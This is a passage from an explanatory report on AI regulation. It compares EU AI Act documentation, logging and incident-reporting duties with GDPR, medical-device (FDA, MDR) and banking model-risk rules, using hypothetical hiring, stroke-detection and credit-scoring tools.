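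New York City's requirement for ratios by race doesn't contradict the European rules, because the firm can use different applicants' data for each. But the firm can't use the same method for both, because the city does not accept race guessed from names or addresses. The auditor there relies on what applicants have chosen to state. If the firm is established in the EU, the GDPR covers its processing even when the applicants live in New York, and it may need a separate ground, such as their explicit consent.

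Once the firm has deleted the records on ethnic origin, an assessor can't recalculate the result, and the firm will need new data to repeat the test the next time the language model changes. The firm can keep the test code, the counts for each group and the invented CVs, all of which an assessor can examine without learning any real applicant's ethnicity.

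## Keeping documentation, logs and incident reports

The firm also has to document its risk analysis and test results so that outsiders can check them. For the CV tool, it needs a technical file under the AI Act and, if it wants an ISO certificate, a set of management records. NIST's framework suggests further records. The tool must log events while it runs, and from December 2027 the firm will have to report serious incidents within days.

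### What has to exist on paper

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the CV tool, the file would hold:

- the intended purpose, the version number and its relation to earlier versions, and the instructions for employers
- the design, including the licensed language model, the firm's changes to it, the main design choices and the origin of the data
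- the metrics, the test data and the results for different groups of applicants, in test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the risk analysis under Article 9 and the arrangements for human oversight
- the changes the firm has made since the first release
- the standards it applied and a copy of its declaration of conformity
- the plan for monitoring the tool after sale

In the July 2026 amendments, the European Union dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to hiring tools.

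Smaller firms can use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The original Act offered it to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the amendments extended it to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff. The form must cover the same elements of Annex IV, so a ten-person start-up still has to describe its tests and risks, but can do so more briefly. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the amendments don't require the authorities that supervise products after sale to accept it. The provider of a CV tool deals with those authorities rather than a notified body, so it should keep the full test reports behind any summary it enters in the form.

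ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to keep "documented information", including the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, evidence of staff competence, and the results of internal audits. A control in its annex covers technical documentation for each AI system, but the firm decides what each group of readers needs. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) adopts the 2023 ISO text unchanged as a European standard.

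NIST's framework recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and a record of each system's intended purpose, known limits, test methods and remaining risks. It doesn't prescribe a file, so one firm could document all this in two pages and another in 200.

| | AI Act technical file | ISO/IEC 42001 documented information | Records under NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The system | Mostly the organisation | Both |
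| Level of detail | Enough for an authority to assess compliance, with minimum contents in Annex IV | Enough to show that the management system works | The organisation decides |
| Who may read it | National authorities, a notified body if one is involved, and equality bodies through the authority | The certification auditor, and customers if the firm agrees | Anyone the firm chooses |

A rejected applicant has no right to see the technical file, but an equality body looking into her complaint can get it. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale. If necessary, that authority must obtain them from the provider. The firm should therefore expect discrimination lawyers, as well as engineers, to read what it wrote about employment gaps.

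### How long to keep each record

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical file, quality management documents and declaration of conformity | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| AI Act logs | Provider and employer, each for the logs it controls | As long as suits the tool's purpose, and at least six months |
| Records under Colorado's act | Firm and employer | At least three years |
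| Employment records and automated-decision data under California's regulations | Employer and other covered parties | Four years from the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later |
| ISO/IEC 42001 documented information | Organisation | It sets its own period |
| Personal data under the GDPR | Anyone who holds them | No longer than the purpose requires |

The Californian rule comes from the state's Civil Rights Council, whose regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. It would affect the firm once a Californian employer bought the tool. The AI Act's ten-year retention period is longer than many software start-ups last, so the Act leaves each member state to decide how the file stays available if the provider goes bankrupt.

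A firm can meet several minimum retention periods by keeping a record for the longest of them. But the GDPR also limits how long the firm can keep personal data. The requirements conflict only if the longest minimum exceeds that limit. The GDPR doesn't state the limit as a number; it depends on why the firm needs the data.

The ten-year file is compatible with the GDPR because software descriptions, test counts and a risk analysis contain hardly any personal data beyond the names of the staff who signed the reports. If an engineer pasted a real CV into the file as an example, the firm would have to justify keeping that applicant's career history until 2037. The firm can avoid this by using an invented CV.

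Logs are harder because they can identify applicants. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise, and the amended Article 2(7) confirms that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR intact. The firm can cite the minimum as a legal duty for the first six months, but after that it needs its own reason to keep the logs. German employers commonly delete a rejected applicant's data about six months after the rejection, because applicants generally have two months to claim discrimination and then three months to sue. If the tool scores a CV on 1 March and the employer rejects the applicant on 1 April, deleting the log entry on 1 October meets the six-month minimum and follows the German practice.

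California's four-year retention period is stricter than the AI Act's six months, but the firm can't comply everywhere by keeping every log for four years. That would probably break the GDPR for applicants in Munich, where nobody needs the entries for that long, so the firm has to set the period separately for each market.

If the firm is based in the EU and stores Californian applicants' data there, the GDPR and the Californian rule cover the same record. Under the GDPR, only a duty in EU or member-state law counts as a legal obligation to process data. A firm can still have a legitimate interest in obeying foreign law and defending itself against claims abroad, so M probably extends to four years. This too is a difference in strictness, though a privacy authority could disagree.

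Article 4a comes closest to contradicting California's rule, because it requires the firm to delete data on ethnic origin once it has corrected a bias. California's rule covers data that go into or come out of an automated-decision system. If that rule applied to the firm's test copy of the ethnic-origin data, and the firm corrected the bias after three months, Article 4a would require the firm to delete the copy while California would require it to keep the copy for another 45 months. The firm could probably avoid the conflict by leaving the original records with the Californian employer and deleting only its own copy.

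### What the logs have to show

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and substantial changes, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the employer monitor how the tool is working. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

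In its 2024 brief, the JRC suggested that a standard could set a basic list of what every system should log, including timestamps, versions, and users' actions and decisions. Each provider would then choose further events in a logging plan, taking into account how much data its system produces.

For the applicant who scored 57 when the employer's cut-off was 60, a useful log entry would give the time, the versions of the tool and the language model, codes for the applicant and the vacancy, her score and the cut-off. It would also record that the recruiter rejected her without opening her CV, which is the misuse the firm foresaw in its risk analysis. An investigator could do little with an entry that gave only the time and the score. Storing the whole CV would let the firm run the case again, but would add a lot of personal data to the log.

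ISO/IEC 24970 is one of two standards meant to settle such details. It describes common logging capabilities and an information model, which is a scheme for organising the log entries. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), is labelled "ISO/CEN parallel processing", meaning that the international and European organisations put the same text to their members at the same time. Voting ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June.

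The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical specification. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds the annex that links the European clauses to the AI Act, on which the presumption of conformity depends. Because the European standard relies on the international one, a firm that wants the presumption may need both documents. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, traces this division of labour to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO takes the lead where experts already agree and CEN works alongside it or adds to the result. ETUC expected ISO/IEC 24970 to support Article 12 directly as well, at least in part, if the Commission assessed it favourably.

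VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft standard prEN 18229-1 separates changes inside a system, such as to its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as new users. The draft sets requirements for using risk management to choose which events to log, for logs used in monitoring after sale, and for what the instructions must tell employers.

Which events a firm chooses to log depends on whose losses it considers, and both standards link that choice to risk management. A firm working from a register of its own business risks might log outages and slow responses, which lose it customers, but leave out the recruiter's cut-off. An assessor should compare the list of logged events with the harms to applicants in the risk file.

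The two texts also belong to different working groups of JTC 21. CEN's engineering group follows ISO/IEC 24970, while the group on foundational and societal aspects is drafting prEN 18229-1. According to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. If the standard is published as planned on 30 May 2027, providers of hiring tools will have six months to apply it.

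### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. There are four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident with the CV tool would nearly always be a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights.

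The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended rule, sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

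The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. The Article 73 reporting duty is therefore very unlikely to apply to the CV tool before 2 December 2027.

The hardest judgement is whether a breach of rights is serious enough to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". It gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, but it doesn't give a number for "large scale". In the earlier example, the CV tool wrongly rejected 3% of women and 1% of men. That looks reportable if the tool treated women worse because of their sex, although the firm could argue that a 3% error rate does not amount to excluding them. The safer course is to send an initial report and argue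 about the scale afterwards.

The two-day limit may also apply more often than firms expect. One operator can commit a widespread infringement by harming people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The firm runs one version of its tool for all customers, so if a fault makes it mark down women, it will do so in Germany, France and Spain at the same time. However, the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, and it is unclear whether equal treatment in hiring also counts.

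Employers will often notice a problem before the firm does. The European Commission says an employer should inform the provider within 24 hours, and must take over the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. Suppose an employer in Lyon finds on Monday morning that the tool has rejected every applicant returning from maternity leave, and tells the firm on Tuesday morning. The time limit in Article 73 runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A cautious firm would assume the limit started on Monday, which means half of a two-day limit has already passed.

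The firm will want to repair the tool immediately, but Article 73(6) forbids any investigation that alters the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless the firm has first informed the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the things to consider. The firm should therefore copy the current version and its settings, suspend the automatic deletion of logs, inform the authorities and then switch off the faulty feature. If the supplier hosts the language model, the firm can't copy it, so its contract should require the supplier to preserve the version in use.

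The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, so a report about the CV tool will normally reach an equality body.

### When another law also requires a report

Article 73(9) of the AI Act prevents some double reporting. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) does the same for medical devices.

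Suppose a power company has built an AI system that decides which districts to disconnect when electricity is short. If the system fails and causes a blackout, the company reports under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. It must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The AI Act report covers a different kind of failure. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poor areas.

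The draft applies this exemption too broadly. It concludes that for AI used in electricity, gas, water and road traffic, the AI Act requires reports only about fundamental rights, because NIS2 and the EU's directive on critical entities cover those sectors. But Article 73(9) exempts only providers that are themselves subject to an equivalent law, and these directives may bind the power company but not a vendor that sells it the software. If the vendor relied on the draft, the cybersecurity authority would learn of the blackout, but the AI authority might not. Other power companies could then keep using the same faulty software.

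Makers of lifts and toys have no such exemption and may have to report the same incident twice. The draft also puts machinery in this group, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B.

One event involving the CV tool could also lead to several reports. If an intruder read stored CVs and changed the settings so that the tool rejected applicants with foreign names, the employer would normally have 72 hours to report the data breach to a privacy authority under the GDPR, and the firm would have to tell the employer about it without undue delay. The firm would also have to report the discrimination under Article 73. If it supplies software that recruiters install, it may have to report the attack under a third law. The European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that since 11 September 2026 this law has required manufacturers of digital products to report actively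 exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.

These duties differ in deadline and recipient. The firm can meet them all, but it needs to know who receives each report. If the firm belonged to the same corporate group as the developer of its language model, it would send its Article 73 report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate deadlines for reporting incidents.

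### How two files on one tool come to disagree

Suppose a reviewer examines the CV tool in October 2028 and finds these entries.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 records | AI Act file | Statement for Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1 | 3.4 | "Current version" |
| Intended use | Support for HR staff | Ranking applicants for interview | Sorting applications, but not rejecting anyone |
| Latest bias test | March 2028 | September 2028 | March 2028 |
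| Wrongful rejections | 1.5% | 5% | Not given |

The documents in this table could differ without anyone having lied. The staff who maintain the ISO certificate update their records before the yearly audit, while the product team updates the AI Act file with each release. A lawyer wrote the Colorado statement narrowly to limit the firm's liability.

Some of the differences may be harmless. Both tests could have found 15 wrongful rejections among 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 were qualified, which is 1.5% of all applicants but 5% of the qualified ones. The reviewer should ask for the counts before concluding that the tool has got worse.

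The difference in versions is a more serious problem, because a test of version 3.1 doesn't support a claim about version 3.4 unless the firm can show that the changes between them don't affect the scores. The intended uses also conflict. If the EU instructions explain how to set a cut-off below which the tool rejects applicants, the firm will struggle to persuade a court in Colorado that it never intended the tool to reject anyone.

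A reviewer can find such conflicts by copying the same items from every file into one table: the version of the tool, the version of the language model, the intended use, the test date, and the result with the numbers it is based on. The dates should also show that the firm set its criteria before the test and finished the test before the release.

The logs provide a further check because the tool creates them automatically while it runs. If version 3.4 appears in the logs from June 2028 but the firm first tested it in September, the firm scored applicants with an untested version for three months. A reviewer can also use logs to find changes missing from the files. For example, the supplier may have replaced the language model in July while every document still lists the tool as version 3.4. The reviewer will see this only if each log entry records the model's version.

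Keeping one source file for all regimes would prevent many of these mismatches. Until it has one, the firm should compare its files before sending any to an authority, because the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information even if the tool works well.

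## Satisfying medical-device and banking regulators

No sector regulator supervises the CV tool, so its maker has to work out from general rules how much evidence is enough. Medical-device and banking regulators, however, had ways of judging software and statistical models long before the AI Act, which now applies on top of the older rules.

A hypothetical company sells software that reads CT scans of the brain and flags signs of a stroke, so that a specialist looks at those patients first. Hospitals in the United States and Germany use it. Many of them have since bought a new type of scanner, and the software performs badly on its images. The company wants to retrain the model on scans from the new machines, and to repeat this every year as equipment changes. It has tested a retrained version on 1,000 scans, 400 of which show a stroke.

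| Scans showing a stroke | Current version finds | Retrained version finds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 from new scanners | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| 320 from older scanners | 300 (93.8%) | 296 (92.5%) |
| All 400 | 360 (90%) | 372 (93%) |

The retrained version finds 12 more strokes overall but misses four more on the older scanners. If the number of false alarms stays the same, a hospital with only older scanners might do slightly worse after the update.

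### Standards that both regulators accept

The company can use much the same risk analysis in both markets because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU both recognise ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Like the AI Act, the standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Analysts often split the probability into the chance that a patient ends up in a hazardous situation and the chance that the situation then injures them.

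The stroke tool creates a hazardous situation when it misses a stroke and the scan waits its turn in the queue. Suppose the hospitals run 10,000 scans a year through the tool, 4% of them show a stroke, and the tool misses 10% of those. If one in eight of the patients it misses suffers lasting damage because of the delay, the expected harm is

10,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 1/8 = 5 patients a year.

The retrained version's miss rate of 7% lowers the figure to 3.5. ISO 14971 lets the company decide whether 3.5 is acceptable, much as the draft European AI standard does. But the company can also weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit, because without the tool scans would be read in the order they arrived. EU device law also requires weighing risk against benefit, whereas the AI Act's definition of risk excludes benefits.

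ISO 14971 has no separate category for interference with fundamental rights. This matters less for a stroke-detection tool than for a hiring tool, because if a stroke-detection tool misses more strokes in women, women suffer more brain damage, which the standard covers as an injury. But the company will discover the problem only if it breaks down its results by sex.

The FDA and the EU both use ISO 13485 as their standard for quality management. The FDA's quality regulation has incorporated it since February 2026, and the EU has cited the European edition as a harmonised standard under its device law. A manufacturer can therefore use one set of procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and changes in both markets. The FDA still does its own inspections, however, and doesn't accept an ISO 13485 certificate in their place.

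### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA has cleared stroke software through its 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A maker ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining that changes which strokes the tool finds would probably require one, so the company would face a new submission every year.

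In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its first application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker does not then need to apply again before making the changes the FDA has authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

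In its description of the modifications, the company could say it will retrain the model once a year on scans from new scanner types, without changing which patients the tool is for. Its protocol would explain where the new scans come from, how staff keep test scans out of the training data, and what results count as a pass. It might require the new version to find at least as many strokes overall as the old one, with the detection rate falling by no more than two percentage points for any scanner group. The impact assessment would discuss the risk that retraining improves results on new scanners but worsens them on older ones, and explain how the pass marks limit that risk.

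The retrained version passes on those terms because the loss on older scanners is 1.25 points. If the company had promised that no group would get worse at all, the plan would not permit the version's release. Chance could easily produce a loss of four scans out of 320, so a careful plan would also specify the size of the test set and the statistical method in advance.

Like the CV firm, the device maker proposes its own pass mark, but an FDA reviewer can reject it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker runs the tests and judges the results itself, so the FDA relies on a procedure it has read and can later inspect. The FDA doesn't review the updated model before it reaches patients unless the maker departs from the plan.

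A plan can't cover every change. The company would need a new submission to offer the tool for children, because its plan covers only adults. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance applies to AI in general and no longer only to machine learning, but that the FDA hardly altered the types of modification it considers suitable. The guidance covers 510(k) clearances, De Novo requests (for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) and premarket approvals, which the highest-risk devices need.

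### The same update in the EU

EU guidance puts software that analyses images to guide treatment decisions in acute stroke in class III, the highest risk class, so the German version probably belongs there. Under Section 4.10 of Annex IX to the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, the notified body that assessed the device must approve any change that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The company would submit test results for the retrained model and an updated clinical evaluation, which is the evidence that the tool works for patients. For most devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body reads the files of only a sample of products.

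The AI Act adds a second test for the same update. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment.

The main guidance on how the two laws fit together comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives, which endorsed it jointly with the EU's AI Board. MDCG (2025) calls substantial modification an "autonomous concept", so how device law treats a change doesn't determine whether it is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The Commission has to publish guidelines on the concept, and the group expects to work out afterwards what they mean for devices.

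The AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance. According to MDCG, a change to a device that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the maker has specified it and the notified body has assessed it. Such a change also should not count as a change to the certified device under Section 4.10. On this reading, the EU has its own version of the FDA's plan.

The stroke tool may not fit that reading, because it doesn't learn in the hospital. The company retrains it in its own offices and releases a new version. The definition in Article 3(23) would exclude any change that the provider had planned, but the express exemption in Article 43(4) and the group's answer about Section 4.10 concern systems that continue to learn. The guidance also isn't binding and can't amend the device regulation. The company should therefore get its notified body's view in writing before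 it releases a retrained version without approval.

The EU guidance is also less detailed about what a plan should contain. Annex IV of the AI Act asks for a detailed description of the changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant. MDCG wants the changes to be "clearly specified and adaptable to the device's evolving nature", and it is hard to do both in one document. The FDA's approach makes this possible by fixing the method and the pass marks but leaving room for data that don't exist yet. An international forum of device regulators was drafting guidance on such plans in 2025, and the group expects the EU to build on it. A company with an FDA plan will therefore have written most of what a notified body is likely to want, even though the FDA's authorisation has no legal effect in Germany.

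| Change to the stroke tool | FDA | EU device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining under an assessed plan, all tests passed | No new submission | Probably no approval if the tool keeps learning after sale; unclear if the maker retrains it | No new assessment |
| The same retraining without a plan | New 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Notified body must approve it if it could affect safety or performance | New assessment if it affects compliance with the requirements |
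| Extension from adults to children | New submission | Notified body must approve it | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |
| Correction of a spelling mistake on the screen | No new submission | No approval | No new assessment |

The three regimes don't contradict each other in any row, because the company can always wait for the slowest approval. But waiting can harm patients, because German hospitals keep using the version that finds only 75% of strokes on the new scanners while the German notified body considers the update.

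As with the lift, a single assessment covers both laws. Under the AI Act, the notified body can examine the training, validation and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and in some cases inspect the model itself. If the data don't meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the model before reapplying. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Act also requires an assessment of the quality management system under Article 17, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition. The company can combine its files and procedures for the two laws, but OpenRegulatory's explainer *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that they must still cover both sets of requirements in full.

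The AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale gives companies a reason not to retrain their models. Retraining might be a significant design change, which would end the exemption. The separate exemption for planned changes might not help, because no notified body would have assessed a plan for the retraining under the AI Act. The company could avoid a good deal of work by keeping the old model, even though the new one finds 12 more strokes in every 400. The Commission's guidelines could reduce this incentive by clarifying when a retraining that a notified body has already approved under device law counts as a significant design change.

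A hospital that builds a similar tool for its own patients faces much lighter requirements, although a missed stroke would harm those patients just as much. In-house devices don't need a notified body if the hospital meets certain conditions, so under MDCG's reading the AI in them isn't high-risk. MDCG promises further guidance on in-house devices because of their "inherent possible risks".

### Proposals to take devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements

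In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the EU's device regulations to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). One clause would move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them by default (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission would have the power to adopt specific acts for devices later. It would not have to use that power, so there might be a long gap between the old requirements and any new ones.

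Parliament tried to make the same move sooner through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and voted for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. One expert quoted there welcomed the prospect of a single route but predicted a "disorderly transition". Before the vote, the campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not make up for the loss.

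The member states preferred to keep both sets of requirements, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* concedes that their position prevailed. Devices therefore stayed in Section A when the Omnibus became law in July. MedTech Europe now calls the revision of the device regulations the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. In the meantime, the Commission has a new power to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate product law, and this power also covers devices.

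The revision is still in progress. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its two concerns are connected. If device law stopped requiring a notified body for a product, the AI in that product would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), whichever section listed the law.

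According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. The maker of the stroke tool can't yet know whether the AI Act will apply to it directly in August 2028. It can still prepare the test data, the clinical evidence and the change plan, because it needs them anyway under device law or in the United States.

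### A credit-scoring model in three countries

Banks have checked their models for many years without notified bodies. Suppose a bank that lends in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany has built a model to estimate the chance that a personal-loan applicant will default within a year. The model adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, which use 60 facts about the applicant. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%.

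American bank supervisors used to judge such models by SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. Many guides to AI governance still recommend it, but the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change.

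The new text is much less demanding. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text had no such threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

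The definition of model risk is also narrower. It has changed from the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation, from decisions based on wrong or misused model results in the 2011 version to the potential for "adverse financial consequences" in the 2026 version. Both definitions put the bank's interests first, but the new one makes it harder to argue that an unfair refusal is itself a model risk.

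The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, has kept a stricter approach. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework.

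In Germany, the model is a high-risk system under the AI Act, because Annex III lists assessments of people's creditworthiness. The bank both built and uses the model, so it is provider and deployer. As with hiring tools, it does its own conformity assessment. The financial supervisor normally enforces the Act. A simpler scoring formula might fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* finds that the boundary is unclear when a bank combines statistical techniques with automated inference or decisions, and says banks end up making conservative assumptions.

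### Independent validation

Validation in banking means checking whether a model works as expected and where its limits are. The Federal Reserve divides it into three parts: examining the model's design and data, comparing its predictions with what happened, and continuing to monitor it as customers and markets change.

Suppose a bank compares its model's predictions with results. The model predicted that 4% of 10,000 borrowers, or 400 people, would default, and 520 did. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the number by about 20. A gap of 120 therefore means that the model is underestimating risk or that the economy has changed, and the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

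This test can miss errors in the model's predictions for rejected applicants, because the bank sees repayments only from people it lent money to. If the model overestimates the risk for recent immigrants, the bank turns them away and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. A validator could find the model well calibrated for all the bank's borrowers even while the bank keeps rejecting people who would have repaid.

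SR 11-7 said that validators should generally be people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. SR 26-2 keeps "effective challenge" by objective experts with sufficient independence, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on how the bank organises its risk management. A separate department can indeed do poor work, but an examiner can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review. SS1/23 still expects a validation function that is independent of the developers and users.

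The AI Act doesn't require a separate validator for this model or for the CV tool. A bank that follows SS1/23 in London would therefore bring more independence to its German assessment than the Act requires, and it would be sensible to use the same validation team in both countries. In Germany, the team would need to cover the Act's requirements on bias, human oversight and logging as well as predictions of default.

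Models bought from vendors are particularly hard to validate. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and compare its results with actual outcomes. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the vendor, as provider, to give its customers instructions and information about the product's accuracy and limits.

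### Explaining a refusal

Neither SR 26-2 nor SS1/23 says what a bank must tell an applicant it refuses, but other laws do. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 9.5% chance of default, against 5% for a typical customer. The bank's software attributes 2.5 points of the difference to heavy use of her credit cards, 1.5 to her short time in her job and 0.5 to a recent loan application. The American letter would name at least the cards and the job. Unlike her income, these figures depend on the method used to calculate them. Because people who have just changed jobs may also use their cards more, another method could divide the points differently. A good validator should therefore test the explanations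 as well as the predictions.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The German letter would have to say whether the score led to an automatic refusal or whether a loan officer could have overruled it, which the American letter can leave out. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an automated credit check, that providing a complex formula does not satisfy that right. EU consumer-credit law also lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review. The Act's right to an explanation may therefore add very little for this loan.

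British applicants rely mainly on data protection law, which lets them contest a significant decision made entirely by computer and ask for a person to intervene.

### Documentation and generative AI

Under SS1/23, records should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand the model and reproduce its results. SR 11-7 similarly called for documentation that people unfamiliar with the model could follow. Its replacement says only that adequate documentation helps a bank manage risk. The AI Act lets a bank keep its technical file with the records it already holds under financial law.

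| | US guidance of 2026 | UK SS1/23 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Losses to the bank | Safety of the bank | Harm to applicants |
| Validation | Objective experts; the bank chooses the structure | A function independent of developers and users | Self-assessment; no separate validator required |
| Reasons for a refusal | Left to credit law | Left to data protection law | AI's role and the main elements of the decision, where no other EU law provides this |
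| Documentation | Enough to support risk management | Enough for an expert to reproduce the results | Minimum contents set by law |
| Generative AI | Outside the guidance | Not excluded | Covered when it is part of a credit-scoring system |

The last row matters if the bank adds a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and summarises their spending for the scoring model. The 2026 American guidance covers traditional models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the scoring model but not to the language model feeding it. The agencies left out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly. The language model therefore has the least specific guidance, even though its errors are the hardest to predict.

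In a footnote, however, the agencies say that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that generative AI remains subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. A validator would still have to test the summaries, because if the language model overlooks rent payments for one applicant in 50, the scoring model receives false data about those applicants and its own quality hardly matters for them.

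The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, whose appendix covered both compliance and the bank's safety. The laws on discrimination and refusal letters don't depend on that guidance, but examiners have lost a document that addressed both subjects.

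### The European Banking Authority's comparison

In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness assessments and credit scores for individuals. It reported in November that it had found no significant contradictions. It regarded the Act as complementary to banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines of its own, but it expected that banks would have to make some effort to combine the two sets of requirements.

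This is good evidence that overlapping rules need not conflict. Banking is a hard test because its long rulebook covers governance, outsourcing, computer security and consumer lending, so credit scoring is a likely place for conflicts with a general AI law to appear. The Act's drafters had also taken care to avoid conflicts by letting banks use their existing governance to meet most of the quality management requirements.

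Comparing legal texts can show that two clauses impose incompatible requirements, but not whether a supervisor will accept a validation report as proof under the AI Act. The comparison also came before the EU cited any AI Act standard. Hogan Lovells notes that satisfying its banking supervisor doesn't automatically make a bank compliant with the Act.

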